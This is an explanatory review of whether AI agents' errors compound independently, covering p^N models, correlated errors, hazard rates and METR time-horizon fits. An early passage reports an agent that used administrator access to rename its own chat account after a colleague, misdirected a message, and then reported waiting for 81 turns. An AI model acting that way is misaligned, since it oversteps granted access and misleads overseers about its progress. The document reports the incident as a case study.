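# Do AI agents' errors occur independently, and does it matter for safety?

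## What does it mean to say that an agent's steps fail independently?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running code or calling a tool, and reading the results. A step is one action, together with the reasoning before it and the result it returns. A run, which research papers often call a "trajectory", is one complete attempt at a task. Long tasks take many steps, so predicting how an agent will do on them requires a way to calculate the reliability of a run from the reliability of a step. The most common way is to multiply together the success probabilities of all the steps. In this independent-step model, every step has the same small chance of going wrong, whatever happened at the other steps, and the whole run fails if any step goes wrong.

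*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that the model has to account for. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

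The renaming is one error and the misdirected message is another. The 81 turns of waiting all follow from a single false belief, that the message had reached Alex. Under the independent-step model, those turns would have to be counted as 81 independent errors or ignored.

### The formula and its inverse

If each step succeeds with probability p and a task needs N steps, the model gives

P(success) = p^N

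If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step and its steps fail independently, it finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time. Its success rate falls below 50% at 69 steps and is 37% at 100 steps and under 1% at 500.

The same equation also runs backwards. Fix the success rate s that is good enough, and ask how long a task the agent can manage at that rate. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

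H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls H the horizon length and uses it to show that the formula also gives grounds for optimism. When accuracy per step is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step raises the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success from 69 steps to 139, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. Progress that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish.

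| Success per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | under 1 |
| 99% | about 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 10 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 | about 100 |

The right-hand column matters more when a failure would be serious. An agent that gets 999 out of 1,000 steps right can take nearly 700 steps before its chance of having made an error reaches 50%, but only about ten before that chance reaches 1%.

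Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and in their own running-sum experiments, step accuracy falls as a run gets longer. It is also not entirely clear what N should count. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number a run ends up containing, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. The formula treats N as fixed in advance, but in a real run N depends partly on the errors.

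### An argument against language models

The formula is well known largely because Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used it to argue that autoregressive language models, the current kind, had no future. These models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Sinha and colleagues credit the argument to LeCun in 2023, while Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces it to a 2022 paper by LeCun.

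In a slide from his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) lets e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He calls models that generate text this way "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an interview the same month, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" but still drew the exponential conclusion from it. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported LeCun making the case again at New York University in September 2025.

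People's verbal explanations of the argument never quite matched the formula. An early forum reply, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, quotes a supporter's account of a chatbot playing chess. The chatbot writes that a queen has been captured when it has not, then continues as if the capture had happened, and its later moves gradually stop making sense. This is a plausible explanation of why long outputs go wrong, but in it the first error causes the others, whereas (1 − e)^n assumes that earlier errors do not affect later ones.

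A commenter on the same post attacked a different part of the argument, pointing out that a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice, and correct it, so its chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits this point to the writer Gwern and adds a separate objection, that errors concentrate on a few "key" tokens, perhaps 5% to 10% of a text, where the model makes a factual claim or a logical turn, and that the rest carry little risk of error.

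Concentrating errors in a few key tokens does not by itself make long outputs more reliable, though. For 100 tokens with an average error rate of 1%, the formula gives a 37% chance of a flawless text. If all of that risk falls on nine key tokens, at about 11% each, the chance is slightly lower, at 35%. Concentration would help if the number of key tokens grew more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on a single benchmark.

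More recent papers apply the argument to agents' steps instead of tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, presents independent compounding as the textbook picture, then lists findings that depart from it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses the formula as a baseline for judging ten models. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models, most of them small or old by now, on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps and compared three curves for the decline in performance. The exponential curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Since no model was perfect at every step on any non-trivial task, Mittal concludes that collapse on long enough tasks is "a mathematical certainty", the strongest claim of the three papers.

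### Three assumptions in one exponent

That certainty holds only if three assumptions about the system are true. Miranda's short essay is useful because it separates these assumptions from the algebra, which nobody disputes.

The first assumption is that the error rate is constant, so step 5 and step 500 carry the same risk. The second is independence, meaning that knowing how one step went gives no information about any other. The third is that the agent cannot recover, so a single wrong step makes the whole run fail. One assumption can be false while the others hold. An agent might get steadily worse over a run without its errors influencing one another. Another agent might make independent errors at a constant rate but repair most of them. In that case, p^N correctly gives the chance of a flawless run but badly understates the chance of finishing the task.

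Wang and colleagues use a toy model to show how much the third assumption can affect the result. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. With no repair, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and only about 5% are clean (0.97^100). If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of cleaning up a contaminated run, about 60% have not failed after 100 steps. The parameters are invented, but the chance of a clean run becoming contaminated is the same in both cases.

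However, the no-recovery assumption is close to right for some harms. Wang and colleagues point out that a malformed tool call can be a task error that the agent later fixes, while an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure whatever the final answer. The renamed account is an intermediate case, because somebody could rename it back, but rewinding the agent to an earlier point in its memory would not undo the change.

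Statisticians have a standard tool for the other two assumptions. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step (or in the next minute), given no failure so far. If the hazard at step t is λ_t, the chance of getting through N steps is

(1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_N)

This is true of any process in which failure is final, whether or not its steps fail independently. The formula p^N is the special case in which the hazard stays at 1 − p at every step. If the hazard falls fast enough, even very long tasks need not end in failure. An agent whose hazard started at 1% and halved with every step would complete a task of any length more than 98% of the time. No real agent behaves like that, but the example shows that an agent can have some chance of failing at every step without being certain to fail eventually.

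The condition "given no failure so far" is easy to overlook. Mittal reports that the hazard rises within runs, citing a fall in average step accuracy from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But that average appears to include steps after a run's first mistake, in which case it is not a hazard rate. Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from mistakes, so such an average would fall over a run even if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant, because more runs would already have gone wrong.

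### Four ways to depart from the formula

The independent-step model can be wrong in four ways, and most disagreements over agents' errors are about which of the four applies.

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. This is called task heterogeneity, or frailty in statistics. For example, two tasks may each need fifty steps, but one is routine and the other requires knowledge that the agent lacks.

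A cascading error is one that makes later errors in the same run more likely, as the misdirected message did for the agent waiting on Alex Turner.

An agent recovers when it solves the task despite an earlier mistake. It may notice the mistake on its own or because a test fails.

Several components, runs or safeguards can fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Wang and colleagues found a clear case in Who&When, a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of the 58 runs in its hand-crafted portion, a model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. These 26 failures came from one defect, so they were not independent.

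Describing agents' errors as correlated is often accurate, but it doesn't explain why they are correlated. Errors can be correlated even when none causes another. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are so easy that it never slips, and that on the other half it slips at 2% of steps, each slip independent of the rest. Across all tasks, the error rate is 1%. But once an observer has seen one slip, the task must be one of the hard ones, so the chance of a slip at any other step in it is 2%.

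Real data have the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failure may have confused the agent, or the files on which it failed may have been the difficult ones. The two percentages are consistent with both explanations, and Wang and colleagues warn that task difficulty may explain part of such patterns. Telling the explanations apart requires an intervention, such as planting an error in the record of a run and checking whether later steps get worse.

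Recovery has the least to do with independence. If an agent can recover from errors, the formula fails even when the errors are uncorrelated, because recovery changes the effect of an error without changing the pattern of errors.

The confusion shows up in published results, where two works reject independence but disagree about whether the formula overestimates or underestimates success. *Beyond pass@1* compares tasks of different lengths and finds that one model succeeds on 22% of long tasks, where the formula predicts 33%. It attributes the shortfall to positive correlation between errors, but long tasks that were also harder at each step would produce the same gap. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work through chains of dependent requests to software services, finds 74% success on chains of twenty segments, where multiplying the separate success rates predicts 41%. Part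 of that surplus may come from the way the benchmark grades chains.

Whether an agent's errors are independent affects how effective a given amount of safety checking is. Reading a random 1% of an agent's steps gives a fair picture of errors scattered evenly through its work, but can easily miss a fault confined to a handful of runs. Two safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand if they fail independently, but as many as one in a hundred if they miss the same actions.

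## Do correlated errors make a long task more or less likely to succeed?

If a single error is enough to ruin a task, and the average error rate stays the same, correlated errors usually make a long task more likely to succeed. A confused agent tends to stay confused, so the errors are concentrated in fewer attempts, and more attempts have none.

For a given number of errors, more runs succeed when the errors tend to occur in the same runs. Suppose an agent gets each of two steps wrong in 10% of its runs, so that 100 runs contain 20 errors. If the errors are independent, the agent gets both steps right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs. If the two errors always occur in the same runs, it gets both right in 90% of them, and if they never occur in the same run, in 80%.

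If e is the chance of an error at each step, then

P(both right) = (1 − e)² + covariance

The covariance is the probability that both steps go wrong, minus e², which is what it would be if the errors were independent. It is positive when the two errors coincide more often than they would by chance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this for agents that work in sequence.

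Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate the point with a two-step task decided by one coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, half of all runs succeed. If step 1 needs heads and step 2 needs tails, no runs succeed. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so multiplying the two rates gives a quarter either way, and no amount of data on each step alone can distinguish the cases.

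### More than two steps

In a task with three or more steps, every pair of errors can be positively correlated and a flawless run can still be less likely than if the errors were independent. For example, suppose that exactly one step of a three-step task goes wrong in 60% of runs, equally often the first, second or third, and all three go wrong in the other 40%. Each step then fails in 60% of runs. Any two steps fail together in 40% of runs, more than the 36% expected under independence, so every pair is positively correlated. Yet no run is flawless, whereas independent steps with the same failure rate would produce a flawless run 6.4% of the time. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that correlations between pairs cannot in general determine the risk of a run with three or more steps.

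Reliability engineers found a condition that is sufficient. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a note from Boeing's research laboratories, call a set of random variables "associated" if the following holds: any two quantities that never fall when one of the variables rises have a covariance of zero or more. Score each step 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the scores are associated, then

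P(all steps right) ≥ P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right) × … × P(step N right)

"Step 1 is right" and "all the remaining steps are right" are both quantities of this kind, so their covariance is not negative, and the chance of both is at least the product of their separate chances. Repeating the argument for step 2 and each later step completes the proof. The 1966 note treats variables with finitely many values, which is enough for right-or-wrong scores. The published paper, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), covers the general case.

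Two plausible patterns of agent error meet the condition. In the first, harder tasks have a higher chance of error at every step, and errors are otherwise independent. In the second, the chance of error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, and is higher if it was. Esary and colleagues derive the result for the second pattern in the case of a machine that alternates between working and being broken. An agent that became more careful after each mistake would not meet the condition.

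Lin and colleagues show where the additional success comes from. The hazard rate counts only runs that have been flawless so far. When errors cluster, those runs do better at the next step than the average run, which may already have gone wrong. The difference between the two success rates is

c × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R) / R)

where p is the average success rate at that step, R is the share of runs still flawless before it, and c is the correlation between being flawless so far and getting this step right. Take a step with a 99% success rate that 37% of runs reach without an error. A correlation of just 0.05 lowers the error rate among those runs from 1% to about 0.35%. The last factor grows as R shrinks, so even a weak correlation can matter a great deal late in a long run.

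Lin and colleagues also measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. Both models they tested were more likely to get a step right if they had made no errors before it, even within a single game. Multiplying the step success rates underestimated the chance of a flawless run at every length beyond a few steps. Their other experiment, on chains of questions, provides much weaker evidence. It found a small positive correlation in one of four conditions, with an interval that barely excluded zero.

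### A derivation with the opposite result

Appendix A.1 of *Beyond pass@1* contains a derivation that contradicts all this. It takes T steps that each fail with probability ε, and sets the covariance between any two failures to ρε². (This ρ is not a correlation coefficient, and it can be much larger than 1.) The variance of the number of failed steps then includes a term that grows with T², which is correct. The appendix infers from this that

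P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

If that were true, success would fall faster than geometrically whenever errors were positively correlated.

The inequality already fails at two steps. The agent whose two errors always fall in the same 10% of runs succeeds 90% of the time. Its ρ is 9, so the supposed upper limit on its success rate is exp(−0.2 − 0.09), or about 75%. With a much weaker dependence, ρ = 1, the agent succeeds 82.0% of the time and the limit is 81.1%. When ε is small, the success rate exceeds the limit once ρ is above about 0.5. Below that, the inequality holds for two steps, but only because exp(−2ε) is slightly larger than (1 − ε)². For every positive ρ, the agent succeeds more often than it would if its errors were independent.

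The appendix is wrong to infer a lower chance of success from a larger variance in the number of errors. A larger variance does mean more runs with many errors, but if the average stays the same, it can also mean more runs with none. The chance of no failure is 1, minus the chance of each single failure, plus the chance of each pair of failures, minus the chance of each triple, and so on. Positive correlation makes pairs of failures more likely, which adds ρε²T(T − 1)/2 to the chance of success, but the appendix gives this term a minus sign.

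*Beyond pass@1* goes further in its discussion, claiming that the chance of failure grows at least in proportion to ε·e^(ρT), "exponentially worse than the independent case". This is impossible, however the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one error never exceeds εT, the sum of the error chances at each step. For ten steps with a 1% error rate, the chance of failure is 9.6% if errors are independent and at most 10% if they are not.

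The paper also recommends that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors (ρ) over reducing the error rate (ε). Reducing ρ while the error rate stayed the same would lower the share of flawless runs. Training an agent not to follow one mistake with another is still a good idea, because it reduces the total number of errors and improves the chance of repairing the first.

### Four models of a 100-step run

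How much correlation helps depends on what produces it. The table compares four models. "Flawless" means that no step ever went wrong.

| Model | Flawless runs | Flawless runs if steps were independent at the same rate | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Independent errors at 1% of steps | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| (b) Easy and hard tasks, errors at 1% of steps on average | 81% | 37% | 81% |
| (c) Errors more likely after errors, 4.8% of steps in the long run | 4.8% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
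| (d) Contamination at 3% of clean steps, no repair | 4.8% | 4.8% | 11% |
| (d) The same, with a 25% chance of repair per step | 4.8% | 4.8% | 64% |

In model (b), 90% of tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step, and the other 10%, the hard tasks, have a rate of 9.1%. The average rate is 1%, as in model (a), so both models average one error per run. But in (b), 91% of the errors occur on the hard tasks. Most runs have no errors, while about 4% have ten or more. If errors were independent, fewer than one run in ten million would have that many.

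Li found this pattern on a small scale in a two-stage security task, where a model first classified network traffic and then identified the attack variant. Errors at the two stages had an average correlation of 0.30 across the tasks and models where Li could compute it. By pairing different models at the two stages, Li traced the correlation to inputs that were hard at both stages, not to using the same model twice.

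In model (c), a step has a 3.0% chance of error after a right step and a 40.4% chance after a wrong one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates in software engineering. If the first step also has a 3.0% chance of error, the chance of a flawless 100-step run is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. The model's long-run error rate is also 4.8%, by coincidence. If errors occurred independently at that rate, the chance of a flawless run would be only 0.7%.

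The 40.4% does not affect the share of flawless runs, because it applies only to runs that already contain an error. That share would still be 4.8% if the 40.4% were 3% or 90%. If any error makes a run fail, later errors cannot change the success rate, but they can increase the damage. The average run contains three errors at 3% and more than twenty at 90%. That difference matters if the errors are deleted files or messages sent to customers, but a benchmark that records only success would give both agents the same score.

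So it is a little misleading to say that cascading errors help. They look helpful in (c) because the average error rate includes all the errors that follow the first. The agent in (c) has exactly as many flawless runs as an agent that makes independent errors at 3% of steps, but it makes more errors.

### When a run can survive an error

The advantage of clustering can disappear if a task tolerates a few mistakes. Suppose that a run succeeds as long as it contains no more than a certain number of errors. Models (a) and (b) then give these success rates:

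| Errors the task can tolerate | (a) Independent errors | (b) Easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 81% |
| 1 | 74% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% |

A tolerance of three errors saves nearly every run when errors are spread out, but it rarely saves the hard tasks when errors cluster, because those tasks usually have more than three errors each. Li proves that positive association helps a system that fails if any part fails, and hurts a redundant system, which fails only if every part does. Li calls this result "dependence duality". Correlation therefore weakens safeguards that back one another up, as Bhardwaj and colleagues also show. A long task that an agent can partly repair falls between these two kinds of system.

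Model (d) is the three-state model of Wang and colleagues, with and without repair. Repair doesn't change how often clean runs become contaminated, so the share of runs that are never contaminated stays the same. But with repair, a contaminated run has a 25% chance of returning to clean at each step and a 5% chance of failing, so only about one contamination in six is eventually fatal. This lowers the rate of fatal errors to roughly 0.5% per step.

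Even a modest repair rate makes a large difference. With a 10% chance of repair per step, 44% of runs survive 100 steps, while doubling the rate from 25% to 50% raises survival only from 64% to 77%. In this model, correlated errors can reduce success by lowering the repair rate, for example when a mistake leaves the agent too confused to notice it.

### What it takes to fall below the prediction

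Average error rates alone are a poor guide to whether a long run will succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues give bounds that hold for any pattern of dependence between errors. If each of 100 steps has a 1% error rate, anywhere from 0% to 99% of runs could be flawless.

The lower extreme could arise if every task contained one trap, at an unpredictable step, and the agent always fell into it. The agent would get 1% of steps wrong and never complete a task. An error at one step would rule out errors at the others, since each run has exactly one. The hazard rate would rise from 1% at the first step to 2% at the 51st and 100% at the last, because each step without the trap leaves fewer steps where it could be.

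The hazard is the chance of a fatal error at a given step if none has occurred so far. When failure is final, an agent can succeed less often than an independent prediction only if the hazard at some step exceeds the error rate used in that prediction. The long task may have been harder at each step, or the agent may have got worse before its first fatal error.

Model (d) shows an agent getting worse in this way. Without repair, 94.5% of runs survive the first ten steps. Treating a 100-step task as ten independent ten-step tasks predicts a success rate of 57%, but the true rate is 11%. The prediction is too high because few contaminations have had time to turn into failures early in a run, and the hazard rises as more runs become contaminated. With a 25% repair rate, the same extrapolation gives 72%, much closer to the true 64%. The intuition about the confused agent is right in this model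 because the confusion comes before the fatal error and makes it more likely.

Lin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents' estimates of their reliability. If multiplying an agent's stated confidence at each step gives a figure far higher than its actual success rate, positive correlation between steps cannot fully explain the gap, so they recommend also checking the stated confidences.

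*Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfall on long tasks to correlated errors. The paper's "direct fingerprint" of correlation is the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask. That share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. But an agent that fails on its first subtask has no earlier subtask to carry a mistake over from. The increase is better evidence that the longer tasks were harder from the start than that errors were correlated.

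## Does agents' success fall with task length as a constant failure rate predicts?

Agents' success falls with task length only roughly as a constant failure rate predicts. In the best-known set of agent results, it falls more slowly than predicted on the longest tasks. A mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the risk of failure never falls during any task. The data therefore do not establish what two analysts concluded in early 2026, that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. A later analysis of the same data suggests, if anything, that the risk rises.

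### How METR measures a time horizon

The results come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs to complete the task.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each agent about six times on every task and scores the results automatically. Finally it fits a curve to the agent's chance of success on a task of length t:

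P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls around it. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic because it is a logistic curve when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A failure rate estimated from these data is therefore a rate per minute of human work, and nobody has a fixed way to convert those minutes into an agent's steps.

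Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure them. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Two months later, Cotra (2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human completion times for the longest tasks are also mostly estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

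*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that models did worse on open-ended work. For example, the models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

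The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

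### A half-life for agents

METR's formula describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

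The constant-failure-rate model is the independent-step model with minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour horizon (50% success on one-hour tasks) would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

Ord argued that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic one, although it has one parameter instead of two. Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. To Ord, the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

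Ord pointed out that people did not fit the model. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant failure rate predicts 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives of an hour and a half. Ord's paper gives 6.25% because of an arithmetic slip, so people departed from the model far more than the paper suggests.

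### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton tried the next simplest model in survival analysis, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The new parameter κ (kappa) sets the curve's shape. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls. When κ is 0.6, for example, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is only 40% of what it was after one hour.

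Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". Ord was impressed that the shape was significantly below 1 for every model, but not by the better fit alone, because a curve with an additional parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had longer horizons than older ones but similar shapes.

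The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference far from it. The table shows this for an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour. The log-logistic row uses a β of 0.83, which makes the curve as steep at one hour as the Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6.

| Curve | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
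| Constant failure rate | 25% | 0.4% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 35% | 9% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 36% | 15% | 11 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 (people) | 41% | 22% | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds |

Among agents with the same 50% horizon, those with a lower shape parameter succeed more often on very long tasks and less often on very short ones. An agent with a shape of 0.6 does better on an eight-hour task than Ord's original model predicts, but the tasks it can complete with 99% reliability are much shorter than that model predicts.

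### Nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR's data are not enough to choose between the Weibull and log-logistic curves. Ord reports that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but that in Hamilton's fits the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve. (The gap in the table is smaller because the two curves there are equally steep at one hour, which fitted curves need not be.) Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

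The figure of 0.04 seconds in the table's last row is a reason to distrust all the figures in that column. It comes from extending a curve, fitted to tasks that take people minutes and hours, to a length at which no tasks exist.

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require a very different benchmark. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the total. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Even METR's 80% horizons are not fully independent measurements, because the same two parameters determine the whole curve. An agent's estimated 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on tasks it rarely solves.

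The uncertainty is just as large for the strongest models of late 2026. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly a work week, would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes under a constant failure rate, about 10 minutes on the log-logistic curve above, and 2 minutes on the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon reaches any given task length 22 months after the 50% horizon does under a constant failure rate, and 37 months after it does on that Weibull curve.

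### Easy tasks outlast hard ones

The hazard could fall with task length even if an agent's failure rate stayed constant within each run, because each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A falling hazard therefore does not establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on, for example because it has understood the problem by the end of the first hour.

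In the earlier mixture, 90% of tasks carry a 0.1% risk of error per step and the other 10% carry a 9.1% risk. The average risk is 1% at the first step, but about 0.11% at the next step among runs that have gone 50 steps without an error. The average falls even though the risk per step on each task stays the same, because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, reducing their share of the surviving runs from 10% to 0.1%.

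Demographers have studied this effect for decades. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors of a generation are hardier on average than the generation was at birth. Ord warned in a 2025 footnote that if some tasks carry more risk per minute than others, the combined curve would look as if the hazard fell over time. The February essay does not discuss this possibility again.

The warning also applies to the comparison with people. METR's human curve combines people of different ability, while each agent has its own curve. Mixing strong and weak people would lower the shape even if each person failed at a constant rate, so the human shape of 0.37 doesn't necessarily mean that people are better than agents at correcting their mistakes.

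METR's tasks do differ in difficulty. GPT-5's horizon is close to the range of 90 minutes to three hours, and on tasks that take people that long, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, then compared it with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore made much less progress than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

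METR's half-hour tasks probably happen to be little harder for a model than its two-minute ones. Reading METR's results as a survival curve would instead imply that agents run into trouble in the first two minutes, run almost no risk for nearly half an hour, and then run into trouble again, which is much less likely. Nguyen and Fithian's curves, which allow success rates to stay flat between those task lengths, predicted held-out results better than their baseline on all 12 of their measures. The baseline already improved on METR's usual fit by using one value of β for all models, a change that Alexander Barry, working for METR, had found improves predictions.

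Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length also change what a horizon means. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an analysis by Jonas Moss that models each task's difficulty as partly explained by its length and partly random. The 80% horizon in that analysis differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether it is calculated for a task of typical difficulty or by averaging over all tasks of the same length.

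### What the curve can establish

Zhao worked out exactly how much a success curve reveals about the hazard within a task. In Zhao's model, each task i has its own difficulty Z_i, which multiplies the hazard throughout, so that

P(success on task i) = exp(−Z_i × (t/s)^k)

where s is a constant that sets the time scale. The exponent k is the shape within a task, as opposed to κ, the shape of the curve across tasks. The hazard within a task rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The model assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length.

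Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with shape κ can arise from any within-task shape k of at least κ, but no smaller one. For METR's log-logistic curve, the lower limit is β. There is no upper limit because, when tasks differ in difficulty, the riskiest always drop out first. This can make a constant or rising hazard seem to fall, but cannot make a falling hazard seem to rise.

Hamilton's shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls within each task (e.g. k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 3). More data of the same kind would not show which is right, because all three remain possible even if the curve is known perfectly. Zhao simulated agents that had a constant hazard on every task, yet a Weibull curve fitted to their results had a shape of 0.53, lower than the shapes Hamilton found for leading models.

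A log-logistic curve with β above 1 would be more informative, because then k must be above 1 as well. β is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes is almost exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its β is about 1.

Running each agent several times on the same task provides the missing information. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². In Zhao's model, squaring p doubles the exponent, and so does making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. It follows that

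P(two runs succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t)

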